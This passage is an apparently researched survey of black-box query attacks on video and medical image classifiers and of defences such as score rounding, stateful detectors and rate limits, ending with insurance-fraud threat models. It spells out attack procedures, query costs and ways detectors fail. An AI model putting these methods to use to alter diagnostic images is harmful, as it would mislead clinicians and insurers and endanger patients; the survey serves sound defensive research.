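VideoPure instead uses a diffusion model trained on video:

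1. An encoder compresses each frame to an eighth of its height and width, with four channels. A 224 by 224 frame shrinks from 150,528 values to 3,136.
2. The diffusion model predicts noise for the first frame, and the defence applies it to the later frames too, so that the added noise stays consistent over time.
3. The model removes the noise in several steps. After each step, the defence adjusts the intermediate result to remove more of the perturbation and preserve the structure of the original video.
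4. The classifier labels several of these intermediate results, and the most common label wins.

The defence works with an existing classifier and needs no training of its own. It slows the classification of ordinary clips, because each one has to pass through the diffusion model and then through the classifier several times. Rebuilding the clip can also remove details that the classifier needs.

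Jiang, Chen and colleagues report that VideoPure performed better overall than other purification methods, including against attackers who knew about the defence. Their black-box test used temporal translation, a transfer attack, and they left out query attacks because they expect services to restrict repeated access. VideoPure's resistance to query attacks is therefore unknown. Its second step uses predicted noise instead of random noise, so it may return more consistent scores than a random defence, which would help a query attacker.

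### Rounding, reshaping or hiding the scores

A service can also make its answers less informative without changing the clip. Suppose a model scores a clip at 0.8100 for bowling, and the score changes by 0.5 per unit of distance along some direction. With $\sigma = 0.001$, the attacker's two queries score 0.8105 and 0.8095. If the service rounds to two decimal places, it returns 0.81 for both, and the attacker estimates a slope of zero.

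Every direction with a similar slope gives the same rounded result, so averaging over more directions doesn't help the attacker. This is an advantage over random noise, which eventually averages out. But if the attacker can use a $\sigma$ of 0.02, the scores are 0.82 and 0.80, and the attacker can measure the slope again. Rounding therefore stops attacks that depend on very small steps but only slows those that can take larger ones. It doesn't change the predicted label, so ordinary users lose only some precision in the scores.

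*Output Randomization* (2021) adds randomness to the model's output scores. This disturbs the score differences an attacker uses to estimate the slope, and a service can limit the changes so that the top label always stays the same. As with noise in the clip, the effect on the estimated slope shrinks as the attacker's steps grow.

Reshaping the scores replaces them with another function of the model's confidence. If the function always rises with confidence, the sign of each score difference stays the same, so the attacker still learns which way to move. A function that sometimes falls as confidence rises can send the attacker in the wrong direction, but it also misleads users who read the scores as confidence. For instance, a customer who sends every clip scoring below 0.6 to a human reviewer would start sending the wrong clips.

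Returning only the label hides the scores but doesn't stop attacks such as Opt-attack, which measure how far a clip must move before its label changes. The label is still exact, and changing or hiding the scores doesn't move the boundary between two classes. A binary search along a line compares points that are far apart at first, so it doesn't rely on tiny differences. Hiding the scores makes NES need far more queries, but Sign-OPT needed only about 13,000 for an untargeted attack on C3D with UCF-101.

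### Comparing new queries with old ones

Most query attacks send many nearly identical clips. In stateful detection, the service stores recent queries and looks for this pattern, since a single query may look harmless even when it is part of a suspicious sequence.

In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) proposed what was, to their knowledge, the first defence that detects adversarial attacks from a user's past queries. A small neural network turns each image into a list of 256 numbers, with similar images close together. For each new query, the detector computes the average distance to the 50 nearest queries from the same user. If this distance falls below a threshold, the service cancels the account and clears its query history.

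On CIFAR-10, a boundary attack that uses only labels triggered an average of 288 detections in 14,720 queries, and label-only NES triggered 6,377 in 325,200. The attacks still succeeded, but an attacker who lost an account at each detection would have needed hundreds or thousands of accounts.

*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) criticised this detector for flagging less than 2% of attack queries. The rate is low because the detector needs 50 stored queries before it can flag the next one, then starts again. It can therefore flag at most one query in 51 (1.96%), a limit that *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) explains for the general case. In the attacks above, the detector flagged almost exactly that share, so it recognised them about as often as it could. However, it stops an attack only if cancelling the attacker's accounts stops it.

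Blacklight aims to reject individual attack queries instead. It rounds the pixel values in steps of 50, so that small perturbations mostly disappear. It then slides a short window along the list of pixel values and computes a hash of each window, a code that changes completely if anything in the window changes. A secret random value in the calculation prevents outsiders from predicting the hashes. Blacklight keeps 50 of the hashes as the image's fingerprint and flags a query that shares more than 25 of them with any earlier query, from any account.

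On ImageNet, Blacklight flagged between 94.9% and 99.9% of the queries in five attacks. It needed an average of three queries to detect score-based NES and 48 to detect the attack that evaded it longest. When the service rejected the flagged queries, no attack succeeded within 100,000 attempts. On CIFAR-10, attackers facing the earlier detector succeeded 78% to 100% of the time if they continued after losing an account. A million fingerprints take about 2 GB, so storage is not a serious obstacle.

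More recent detectors, such as the one in *AdvQDet* (2024), also compare each query with the most similar stored query. Attacks that change only a few frames or a small patch might be especially easy to detect this way, because most of the clip stays the same from one query to the next.

Query detectors cannot catch transfer attacks, which don't need a series of queries to the target model. Chen, Carlini and Wagner therefore combined their detector with a model trained on adversarial examples from several other models. This reduced the success rate of a one-step transfer attack from 73.8% to 14.4%, but raised the error rate on clean images from 7.8% to 14.6%.

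### Rate limits and identity checks

Rate limits, which restrict how many queries an account can send in a given time, help most against attacks that need many queries. Chen, Carlini and Wagner quote a 2019 limit of 1,800 queries per minute for Google's image service. At that rate, V-BAD's average targeted attack on I3D with Kinetics-400 would take half an hour. With a limit of 1,000 queries per day, it would take 55 days. The average untargeted attack needs only 1,012 queries, so it would finish on the second day. A limit tight enough to stop the untargeted attack would also block many ordinary customers.

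How well limits and bans work depends on how hard it is to open another account. Requiring a payment card, a verified phone number or a contract makes each new account more expensive and its owner easier to trace. These checks also put off legitimate users and oblige the service to protect their personal data. Comparing queries across accounts, as Blacklight does, makes the defence less dependent on such checks.

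### False alarms and ordinary video

Both detectors had a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% or less on standard image datasets. Even at that rate, most alarms can be false, because ordinary queries far outnumber attack queries. Suppose a service has 1,000 customers who each send 100 clips a day, and the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of those clips. That makes 3,000 false alarms in a 30-day month. If the service also receives one attack of 1,012 queries that month and the detector flags 97.6% of them, it gets 988 correct alarms, so about three-quarters of all its alarms are false.

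The service's response to an alarm matters even more. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a customer who sends 3,000 ordinary clips a month can expect three false alarms. If the service only rejects flagged clips, the customer loses those three. If it cancels accounts after one alarm, an innocent customer has a $0.999^{3000}$, or about 5%, chance of keeping their account for the month. To wrongly ban no more than 1% of customers a month, the detector could flag only about one ordinary clip in 300,000. These figures assume that false alarms are independent.

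False alarms would be much more common with video. Chen, Carlini and Wagner set their detector's threshold by assuming that users send the CIFAR-10 training images in random order, and Li, Shan and colleagues used image test sets for Blacklight. Almost every picture in these collections shows something different. A fixed camera that submits one frame per second of an empty corridor sends 86,400 nearly identical pictures a day. Blacklight's coarse rounding would erase much of the remaining difference between them, and Chen, Carlini and Wagner's detector would have its 50 close neighbours within a minute. Even if only half of the frames matched an earlier one, this camera would cause 43,200 false alarms a day, compared with 100 from all the other customers.

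Services that accept whole clips have the same problem. Two 16-frame clips that start one frame apart share 15 frames. People also re-upload the same video at a different quality, and separate programmes share opening titles or news footage.

Raising the required similarity would reduce these alarms but also let more attack queries through. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, derived an upper limit on the detection rate for a given false-alarm rate. The limit falls as ordinary queries become more alike. A video detector may therefore raise more false alarms, or catch fewer attacks, than the image results suggest.

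A service can safely handle exact duplicates by returning the stored answer, which gives an attacker no new information. It could also group the frames from a known camera into one session and set a separate threshold for that session. Replaying recorded traffic through the detector in its original order is the only reliable way to measure the false-alarm rate, because shuffling the traffic would separate the near-duplicates that cause false alarms.

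### Why the tester must know about the defence

The easiest way to test a defence is to make adversarial clips for the undefended model and then switch the defence on. This shows whether those clips still fool the model, but not whether an attack that queries the defended model would succeed. The two results can differ greatly. When the defence is random noise, an attack with a tiny step fails, but the same attack with a larger step may succeed almost every time.

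Gradient masking can mislead testers into overrating a defence. Some transformations have no useful gradient, and random ones give a different gradient each time. White-box testers therefore replace the transformation with a smooth approximation or average over the randomness. If accuracy then collapses, the defence seemed robust earlier only because the test was weak.

Research has shown that attackers can defeat published query detectors by adapting to them, so a high detection rate against standard attacks is not enough to show that a detector is secure. A defence that depends on a secret design fails once someone guesses or leaks that design. The tester should therefore know everything about the detector except values that the service can easily replace, such as the secret value in Blacklight's hashes.

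A tester evaluating a defence should tune the attack to it and count rejected queries towards the query budget. The tester should also run the same attack on the undefended model and measure the defended model's accuracy on clean clips. If the defence is a detector, the tester should report how many ordinary customers it would block.

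## Query attacks on medical image models

An attacker can use the same loop on a medical image model as on a video classifier: query the model near the current input, estimate how the loss changes, take a step, and bring the result back within the perturbation bound. None of these steps depends on what the input shows, but medical models have different inputs and outputs, and there is less evidence about attacks on them. *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) lists more than 50 attacks on medical models but labels only six as black-box attacks that use the target's outputs. Most of the others assume white-box access.

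### What changes in the inputs and outputs

Medical classifiers often have few classes. A pneumonia detector may return only "normal" or "pneumonia", with two scores that add up to one. If its API returns the top label and its score, the attacker can work out the other score by subtraction. With only two classes, a targeted attack is the same as an untargeted one, so the attacker doesn't need to start from an image of the target class and slowly tighten the bound, the process that made targeted attacks on video take so many queries.

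Other models return a separate score for each of several findings, because a patient can have more than one. CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays, has 14 such labels. A tester attacking one of these models has to decide whether success means changing one particular finding or any of them.

X-ray, CT and ultrasound images are usually grey, with one value per pixel. Networks trained on colour photographs expect three values, so the software copies the grey image into all three channels. An attacker who submits a grey file controls a third as many values as one who submits a colour array. A test that changes the channels separately produces images no scanner would make, and it may overstate the risk.

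Medical files can also store finer differences than ordinary video. CT scanners typically record 12 bits per value, or 4,096 levels, so one level is about 0.00024 of the full range. The search distance of 0.001 that Jiang and colleagues used for untargeted attacks on video is about four levels in a 12-bit file, so the file can record it. Their targeted distance of $10^{-6}$ is smaller than one level even in a 16-bit file, so rounding would remove it.

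The extra precision of CT images helps only if it reaches the model. Software often shows only a narrow range of densities, called a window, spread over 256 grey levels. A bound of 8 grey levels allows a change of about 12.5 density units if the window covers 400 units, but about 125 if it covers the full range of about 4,000. A bound for a CT model is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester also reports the window.

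Standardised views probably help attackers who want a universal perturbation, one fixed change that works on many images. Chest X-rays are taken from a few fixed angles, so a pattern that disturbs the lungs in one image will also fall on the lungs in the next. The universal perturbation results below fit this explanation, but the study did not test it separately.

### Smaller images and much larger volumes

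The table compares some medical inputs with the 32-frame colour clip from the earlier size comparison. The last column gives the expected cosine similarity between the true gradient and an NES estimate from 50 pairs of queries.

| Input | Values | Compared with the clip | Cosine, 50 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey image, 224×224 | 50,176 | 1/96 | 0.032 |
| Ultrasound frame, 256×256 | 65,536 | 1/74 | 0.028 |
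| Colour skin image, 299×299 | 268,203 | 1/18 | 0.014 |
| Grey X-ray, 2,048×2,048 | 4,194,304 | 0.9 times | 0.0035 |
| Colour clip, 32 frames of 224×224 | 4,816,896 | 1 | 0.0032 |
| Ultrasound clip, 91 frames of 256×256 | 5,963,776 | 1.2 times | 0.0029 |
| CT volume, 512×512×300 | 78,643,200 | 16 times | 0.0008 |

These ratios overstate the differences in query counts. Suppose an exact sign step lowers the loss equally on two inputs, and all components of each gradient have the same magnitude. The progress of an NES step is then inversely proportional to the square root of the number of values in the input. The small grey image would need about a tenth as many queries as the clip, and the CT volume about four times as many as the clip.

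Published query counts for natural images and video loosely fit this rule. NES averaged 1,735 queries on the image classifier Inception v3, whose input is the size of the colour skin image. In untargeted attacks on the video model I3D, plain NES averaged between 3,167 and 11,571 queries, roughly two to seven times as many, whereas the rule predicts about four times as many. This is only a rough check because the budgets and datasets differed, and none of the medical studies below tested the rule.

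Upload time may limit an attack on a whole CT volume more than the number of queries does. At two bytes per value, each uncompressed volume is 157 megabytes, so ten thousand queries would require uploading about 1.6 terabytes, which takes 35 hours at 100 megabits per second. If the model first shrinks the volume or cuts it into blocks, the attacker has fewer values to search, but the API may still require the full volume for each query.

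### One perturbation for many patients

The fullest test of a query attack on medical classifiers comes from Koga and Takemoto (2021), in *Simple black-box universal adversarial attacks on medical image classification*. They turned SimBA, the method that tries small changes and keeps the useful ones, into a search for a universal perturbation:

1. The attacker collects a set of images and records the model's label and score for each.
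2. Starting with no perturbation, the attacker picks a random low-frequency wave pattern and subtracts a small multiple of it from the perturbation.
3. A projection limits the perturbation's size. The attacker then adds the perturbation to every image and queries the model on the whole set.
4. If the scores for the original labels fall in total, the attacker keeps the change. Otherwise the attacker tries adding the pattern instead.
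5. The search stops when every label has changed or after 5,000 rounds.

For example, if a change lowers the score on three images by 0.05, 0.02 and 0.04 and raises it on a fourth by 0.03, the total falls by 0.08, so the attacker keeps the change. In a targeted attack, the attacker keeps changes that raise the total score of the target class.

Koga and Takemoto attacked classifiers that sort skin lesion images into seven classes, retinal scans into four, or chest X-rays into two. The retinal scans came from optical coherence tomography (OCT), which images the layers of the retina in cross-section. For each task, they adapted three networks already trained to classify ImageNet photographs. They built the perturbations from 1,000 skin images, 800 retinal scans and 200 X-rays, and tested them on other images.

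The perturbation's norm could be at most 4% of an average image's norm for skin images and X-rays, and 8% for retinal scans. Under the L-infinity norm, the 4% limit lets each pixel value change by up to about 10 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, and the 8% limit by about 20. The table shows the percentage of images whose label changed, with the result for a random perturbation of the same size in brackets.

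| Images and bound | Inception V3 | ResNet50 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, L2 | 78.8 (13.6) | 71.9 (11.1) | 76.6 (5.3) |
| Skin, L-infinity | 65.6 (10.2) | 33.9 (8.6) | 38.9 (3.6) |
| Retina, L2 | 31.7 (1.6) | 5.5 (1.3) | 40.9 (0.7) |
| Retina, L-infinity | 44.9 (3.3) | 69.3 (4.3) | 75.1 (2.0) |
| X-ray, L2 | 41.8 (2.1) | 51.5 (5.9) | 50.0 (1.8) |
| X-ray, L-infinity | 44.1 (2.6) | 50.9 (6.2) | 50.0 (2.4) |

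The search beat random noise in every case, but only barely for ResNet50 on retinal scans with the L2 bound. These figures include any change of label, even if the original label was wrong, so they are not quite attack success rates.

#### Why the X-ray attack stopped at about 50%

The perturbation made the models classify almost every X-ray as pneumonia, which left them useless for diagnosis. The success rate understates this effect because it counts only changed labels. Half of the test images already showed pneumonia, so the rate levelled off near 50%.

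Universal perturbations can do better than this. Koga and Takemoto cite white-box versions that reached about 80% on the same task by making the models confuse the two classes in both directions. Their own search had less information and mostly found the easier change, from one class to the other but not back.

The targeted attacks show how uneven that change was. These are the percentages of images that received the target label, again with random perturbations in brackets:

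| Network | Melanoma | Mole | Retinal disease | Healthy retina | Pneumonia | No pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 60.9 (10.4) | 63.8 (64.8) | 92.2 (25.2) | 27.3 (27.2) | 91.8 (45.9) | 67.1 (54.4) |
| ResNet50 | 81.2 (10.6) | 76.0 (66.6) | 93.5 (24.8) | 28.6 (28.3) | 97.6 (42.4) | 53.8 (57.6) |
| VGG16 | 79.0 (7.7) | 80.0 (72.4) | 97.9 (24.6) | 25.1 (26.5) | 97.1 (48.5) | 97.4 (51.5) |

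All nine attacks towards a serious diagnosis worked well. Of the nine attacks towards a harmless label, only the one on the VGG16 X-ray model worked nearly as well. Even the 80.0% success rate for the mole label is a small gain, because 72.4% of the images received that label under random noise. An attacker who wants to hide disease would have had much less success than one who wants to cause false alarms, a difference that an average over both directions would hide.

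#### How many queries it took

Koga and Takemoto say that their method needs few queries, but they give no total. Their algorithm queries the full set of images once or twice per round, so 5,000 rounds take 5 to 10 million queries for skin images, 4 to 8 million for retinal scans and 1 to 2 million for X-rays. At the 2019 price of $1.50 per 1,000 images quoted earlier, the perturbation for skin images would cost between $7,500 and $15,000.

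They also argue that the number of queries matters little, because the attacker only has to make them once. That holds only for an attacker with many images to alter. Using wave patterns, SimBA took a median of 582 queries to attack a single ImageNet image. At that rate, the skin perturbation takes as many queries as roughly 9,000 to 17,000 separate attacks.

Using fewer images to compute the perturbation reduces the number of queries. With 100 skin images, the search would take between 500,000 and a million queries. The resulting perturbation still changed more than half of the labels on new images for Inception V3 and VGG16, but only about 30% for ResNet50. With 500 images, it changed more than 60% for all three networks.

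### Changing the scanner settings instead of the pixels

Byra, Styczynski and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial attacks on deep learning models for fatty liver disease classification*, reduced the search to three numerical settings that an ultrasound machine uses to turn recorded echoes into a picture. One corrects for the sound that tissue absorbs, and the other two determine the weakest and strongest echoes that the picture distinguishes.

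The attack changes these three settings but not the echoes. It measures how each setting affects the classification loss by two-sided finite differences, which takes six queries per step, and then moves each setting by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss. From their starting values, the settings reach their allowed limits in at most ten steps in one direction, so an attack takes roughly 70 queries if it also checks the label at each step.

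In the published example, the attack raised the absorption setting from 0.9 to 1.05 and the lower threshold from 10 to 11.5 decibels, and reduced the upper threshold from 55 to 54.5. The model then misclassified a fatty liver. The attack worked on 13 of the 27 cases (48%) that the model had classified correctly. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 31% to 66%.

The attacker needs the recorded echoes or control of the software that processes them. But the same failure could happen by accident, because clinicians change these settings to get a clearer picture. Byra and colleagues had trained the model on this scanner's images at only one group of settings, and they suggest adding images made with other settings. They did not test random settings within the same limits, which would show whether ordinary variation causes similar errors.

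### Changing only a few pixels

*One pixel attack for fooling deep neural networks* (2017) attacked image models using differential evolution, with only the model's class probabilities as feedback. STDE uses the same search method to place its patches. A medical image is usually much larger than the 32 by 32 pixel pictures on which one-pixel attacks worked, so a single pixel has less influence.

In *Attacking medical images with minimal noise*, Wang, Wildgruber and Wang (2024) started with random noise over the whole image. Once the noise changed the model's label, their algorithm repeatedly discarded some of the altered pixels and kept the smaller set if the label was still wrong. The final images had between 7 and 55 altered pixels out of 50,176, with averages of 30 for chest X-rays, 18 for skin lesions and 11 for retinal photographs.

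In the later study, the first step, adding random noise, was enough to make the model miss the disease in every diseased chest and retinal image and in 64% of the skin images. A model that fails this often can be fooled without an optimised attack. In Koga and Takemoto's tests, random perturbations changed at most 6.2% of the X-ray labels. The later study sets no comparable limit on the noise and gives no query counts, so its results are a poor guide to how hard a well-trained medical classifier is to attack.

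### Attacks on segmentation

Many medical models outline an organ or a tumour instead of naming a disease. These segmentation models label each pixel, for example as nodule or background. The usual score is the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area shared by two outlines divided by the sum of their areas. Two outlines of 100 pixels each that share 47 pixels have a Dice coefficient of 0.47.

*DEAttack* (Cui, Chang and colleagues, 2021) used differential evolution to attack segmentation models on public datasets and one clinical dataset. Dong and colleagues report that the attack altered about 1% of the pixels and saved time by choosing sensitive regions and colours from the original image in advance. Cui and colleagues claim better results than gradient-based methods, which is unusual for an attack with less information. The comparison would be weak evidence about the models unless the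 gradient attacks were carefully tuned.

Dong and colleagues also describe a version of Square Attack for X-ray segmentation. It learns where to place its changes and needs few queries to alter the model's labels inside the outlined region.

#### A test with 500 queries

*Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning-Based Thyroid Nodule Segmentation in Ultrasound* (Dietrich and McShannon, 2026) is the most recent detailed test. The attacker saw only the model's final outline of the nodule, without probabilities, and could send 500 queries. One attack strengthened speckle, the grainy texture of ultrasound, near the predicted outline. The other disturbed a band of frequencies that contains much of the tissue's texture.

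| Condition | Dice | Similarity to the original (SSIM) | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.76 | 1 | 0 |
| Speckle attack | 0.47 | 0.94 | 0.27 |
| Frequency attack | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.09 |

Five hundred queries were enough to do serious damage, even though the API returned no scores. This is probably because an outline contains far more information than a class label. The attacker can see gradual progress as the outline shifts by a few pixels at a time, whereas a classifier's label stays the same until the attack succeeds. If so, hiding the probabilities protects a segmentation model much less than it protects a classifier.

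The perturbations were large, however. A change of 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1 is about 69 steps out of 255, more than five times the usual bound of 0.05. Dietrich and McShannon tested one image from each of 31 nodules and did not compare the attack with a single random draw of speckle, so it is unknown how much the 500 queries improved on random speckle. Their attacker also measured success against a radiologist's outline. A real attacker might not have one, but could use the model's original outline instead.

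The three defences tested all alter the image before segmentation. Blurring and filtering worked best against the speckle attack, raising the Dice coefficient from 0.47 to 0.57 and recovering about 36% of what the attack had removed. The other two defences, which average over random changes, recovered 29% and 28%. None of the three gave a statistically significant improvement against the frequency attack. All three had almost no effect on results for clean images.

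These results probably flatter the defences, because Dietrich and McShannon made the adversarial images against the undefended model.

### Medical video and volumes

The thyroid images came from short ultrasound clips, but the model processed each frame separately. The attack therefore provides no direct evidence about networks that combine information across frames. None of the medical query attacks described above targeted such a network, so the suggestions below are inferred from research on ordinary video.

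Ultrasound clips and endoscopy footage are the medical images most like ordinary video. The motion-excited sampler could follow a beating heart or moving tissue. It may work less well in endoscopy, where the camera moves through the body and shifts almost the whole picture. If a medical file has no motion vectors, the attacker would have to calculate optical flow, which usually gave worse results on ordinary video.

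Neighbouring slices of a CT volume resemble each other as neighbouring video frames do, although the volume has no movement. GEO-TRAP's shifted and resized noise could therefore be tested first. Resizing seemed to provide most of its advantage, so a simpler test would use coarse blocks of noise that extend across several slices. Comparing the two would show whether changing the noise from slice to slice matters.

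V-BAD may work well against medical models adapted from public image networks, a common approach when medical data are scarce. On ordinary video, it needed unusually few queries against the recurrent model, which contained such a network. This advantage could disappear if training on medical images changes the network enough.

The way a model combines its slices could matter more than any of these choices. If a model reports a tumour when any one of 300 slices scores above a threshold, an attacker can cause a false alarm by altering one slice, but to hide a tumour must bring every slice that shows it below the threshold. A tester should measure these two attacks separately.

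### Vision-language and foundation models

Recent attacks on medical vision-language models, which answer questions about an image or find what a text describes, have mostly avoided queries. *When Background Matters* (2026) introduces MedFocusLeak, a transfer attack that also draws the model's attention away from the relevant part of the image. In an evaluation with 30 images per scan type, three medical interns gave it an overall score of 3.75, compared with 3.2 and 2.8 for two earlier transfer attacks, but it took longer to run.

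*Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Vision-Language Models in Medical Image Segmentation* (2025) tested only white-box attacks on one model, CLIPSeg. It describes the resulting drop in the Dice coefficient as marginal and leaves black-box attacks to future work. *CoRPA* (2025) is a black-box attack on chest X-ray classifiers. It alters the medical concepts in a radiology report and uses a generative model to create a new X-ray from the altered report, instead of searching for a small perturbation.

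These papers don't show how many queries an attack on a medical vision-language model would take. A free-text answer gives the attacker no convenient score. If a question allows only "yes" or "no", the model acts as a two-class classifier that returns only a label, so Sign-OPT would be a reasonable first attack to try.

In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) tested seven networks, trained only on ImageNet, on four medical datasets. Transfer attacks between convolutional networks succeeded on 52.8% of chest X-rays and 95.4% of skin images. Those between transformers succeeded on 84.5% to 100% of images, depending on the dataset. Because the networks had never learned to recognise the diseases, these rates measure how easily their outputs change, not how often an attack would overturn a correct diagnosis.

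### Are medical models easier to fool?

*Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Ma, Niu et al., 2019) concluded that medical image models can be easier to attack than models of natural images. White-box attacks on classifiers of retinal photographs, chest X-rays and skin lesions succeeded with smaller perturbations. The paper proposes two causes. Some medical images contain complex biological textures, which create many regions where the model is very sensitive to small changes. The networks are also larger than these tasks need, which can make the loss change sharply around each image.

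If the second cause is right, a smaller network should be harder to fool. Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues (2022), in *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness*, tested this with networks of similar accuracy on clean images. Under a white-box attack on chest X-rays, a small five-layer network still classified 88.4% correctly, compared with 0.8% for ResNet-50. The gap was smaller on the other two datasets, at 92.6% against 43.6% for skin images and 78.4% against 36.1% for retinal scans.

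The fragility that Ma and colleagues found may therefore come from the choice of network rather than from medical images themselves. The published comparison exaggerates the gap between networks, since its table uses the perturbation size at which the most and least robust ones differed most. The table also probably contains a copying error, since four of the five networks have the same clean accuracy on the skin dataset as on the retinal one, to two decimal places. Both attacks relied on gradients, so a query attack such as Square Attack would help check whether the small network is robust or just has misleading gradients.

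Adversarial training also helped considerably. With it, the small ResNet-8 classified 82.1% of chest X-rays correctly under a perturbation ten times larger than the one that had previously reduced its accuracy to 15.1%. Its accuracy on clean images fell from 97.4% to 94.0% for chest X-rays and from 95.5% to 78.1% for retinal scans.

Transfer learning may also make medical classifiers vulnerable. *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification* (2022) found that universal perturbations made from ordinary photographs also fool medical classifiers adapted from ImageNet networks. These classifiers seem to keep some of the original networks' weaknesses, so an attacker can prepare a perturbation without any medical images.

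The claim remains untested for query attacks. A steeper loss should help an attacker, because each NES step makes progress in proportion to the gradient's length. But the medical studies used different bounds, query budgets and measures of success from the studies on natural images, and several did not report query counts. A fair comparison would train the same network on medical and natural images, with the same input size and number of classes, and run one query attack on both with the same bound and query budget.

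Ma and colleagues also found that medical adversarial examples are easy to detect. Simple detectors that use the network's internal features achieved an AUC above 98% against every attack they tested, where 50% is chance. They suggest that the perturbations spread far beyond the diseased area and produce unusual features there. The wave patterns in Koga and Takemoto's attack also cover the whole image, so a similar detector might catch them. However, the 98% figure applies to attacks that ignore the detector, and Dong and colleagues describe a later white-box attack designed to keep these internal features close to those of clean images.

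## Access to medical imaging APIs and how to protect them

A query attack on a research copy of a medical model does not harm patients. To do harm through a working service, an attacker has to submit many images, see an output that shows whether each change helped, and alter the image that a real decision depends on. The clinician also has to miss the change, and the attacker has to gain something from the wrong result. Koga and Takemoto assume a closed API that returns confidence scores for every query. Whether a real attacker has that access depends on where the software runs.

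### Hospital archives, cloud services and consumer apps

In a typical hospital, scanners send their images to a picture archiving and communication system (PACS), where radiologists view them. Analysis software on the hospital network copies images from this archive and sends its findings back. An outsider would have to break into the network before submitting any images to the software. An employee might already have access, but anyone who can replace images in the archive could also swap two patients' scans without querying the software.

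A cloud service runs the model on the provider's servers, and hospitals upload images through an API. An attacker needs only a customer account to query the model, and could be an employee, someone with a stolen password, or a company with its own account. A few hundred extra queries may not stand out among a large hospital's daily uploads. But an attacker who uses these queries to perfect a perturbation still has to get the altered image into the patient's record.

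Users of a consumer app, such as one that assesses photographs of moles, supply the image themselves, and often no clinician checks the result. Most users who submitted an adversarial image would mislead only themselves, so they would benefit only if an insurer or doctor relied on the app's answer. The table shows typical arrangements, though individual products differ.

| Condition | Hospital archive | Cloud service | Consumer app |
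|---|---|---|---|
| Submitting many images | Requires access to the hospital network | Requires a customer account | Open to any user, within the app's limits |
| Seeing a useful output | Findings in the radiologist's viewer, sometimes with scores | Labels, scores or outlines, depending on the API | Often only a risk category |
| Altering the image that counts | Requires control of the archive or the path to it | Possible for whoever uploads the image | Easy, since the user supplies the image |
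| Escaping notice | A radiologist normally reads the image too | Depends on how the customer uses the result | Often no clinician is involved |
| Gaining something | Fraud or sabotage | Fraud or better trial results | Little, unless someone else relies on the result |

### The case for fraud

The best-known argument that someone would attack medical models is financial. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, point out that US insurers process billions of claims a year and their decisions direct trillions of dollars. Healthcare providers want to maximise these payments and insurers want to minimise them. As insurers hand more decisions to algorithms, providers have more reason to learn what the algorithms accept.

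Providers already shape their claims to get them approved. Some bill for a more expensive service than the one they performed, which is known as upcoding. Others stay within a grey area. For example, the Endocrine Society's website advised doctors not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers were likely to reject that combination. It recommended billing for the conditions that make up the syndrome, such as high blood pressure.

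Finlayson and colleagues describe how insurance fraud could escalate with medical images. Suppose an insurer pays for a mole's removal only if a classifier rates its photograph as melanoma. A dishonest clinic might first send photographs of other patients' moles. If the insurer starts checking that each photograph shows the right patient, the clinic could add an adversarial perturbation to the real one. In their demonstration, a perturbation too small to see changed a classifier's rating of a benign mole from benign with over 99% confidence to malignant with 100% confidence.

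A query attack would be awkward to carry out against the insurer itself, because each query would be a payment request for a named patient. SimBA's median attack on an ordinary photograph took 582 queries, so a clinic sending ten requests a day would need about two months, and every request would show nearly the same mole. The attack becomes more realistic if the insurer uses a commercial classifier that the clinic can also buy access to. The clinic could then run the queries through its own account and send the insurer only the finished image.

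Drug and device trials offer a more direct route for an attack. Regulators had expressed interest in letting algorithms measure whether a treatment works, for example by comparing images taken before and after it. A company could add adversarial noise to the later images to make the improvement look larger. It would hold the images and profit from the result, and it would have unlimited queries if it ran the measuring software itself. Independent analysis of the original scanner files would remove much of this opportunity.

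A doctor might manipulate a model's input to help a patient rather than out of greed. Finlayson and colleagues imagine a doctor who is sure that a patient needs an opioid painkiller but expects the insurer to refuse it based on a risk model. The doctor adds particular phrases or billing codes to the record to get approval. This example involves text and codes, but a doctor could justify altering an image in the same way.

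### Doubts about the threat

In Axios' *A blind spot for medical AI* (2019), Finlayson himself dismisses the most alarming scenario, a malicious doctor manipulating cancer diagnoses, because there are "way more effective ways to kill a person". There are also easier ways to commit fraud. Upcoding takes no machine learning, and the dishonest clinic in the mole example tries a simpler trick first.

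Researchers also disagree about what follows from the complexity of medical software. Finlayson and colleagues argue that hospitals find their systems hard to update, which would delay new defences. Dong and colleagues also describe diagnostic systems as complex and unlikely to change, but find it difficult to imagine how attackers would carry out these attacks in practice. Both views can be right, because a model that rarely changes gives an attacker with access more time, but a complex system makes that access harder to get.

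In 2019, Finlayson and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet found a sophisticated adversarial attack in health care. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2019) also said that adversarial examples had "yet to make a significant impact in the wild". In 2024, Dong and colleagues still presented misdiagnosis and insurance fraud as possible consequences of such attacks. The real incidents described in the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) are of other kinds, such as the WannaCry ransomware and a 2020 ransomware attack that forced a German hospital to divert patients.

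The lack of known attacks is only moderate evidence of safety, because a successful attack would look like an ordinary model error. An investigator could prove otherwise only by comparing the image with an unaltered original. Even a human reviewer might not be able to tell that the model was wrong. Finlayson and colleagues note that experts often can't agree on whether a borderline mole is cancerous, so an attacker could alter only borderline cases.

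*Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, a 2018 preprint by Finlayson and colleagues, argued that medicine may be uniquely susceptible to such attacks because of its financial incentives and technical weaknesses. In their 2019 article, they were more cautious about the remedy, warning that early rules could lock hospitals into defences against the wrong threats and that holding back useful algorithms until they are fully resistant might do more harm than good. The sensible first steps are therefore those that also protect against stolen passwords, mixed-up files and ordinary model errors.

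### Safeguards and what they cost clinicians

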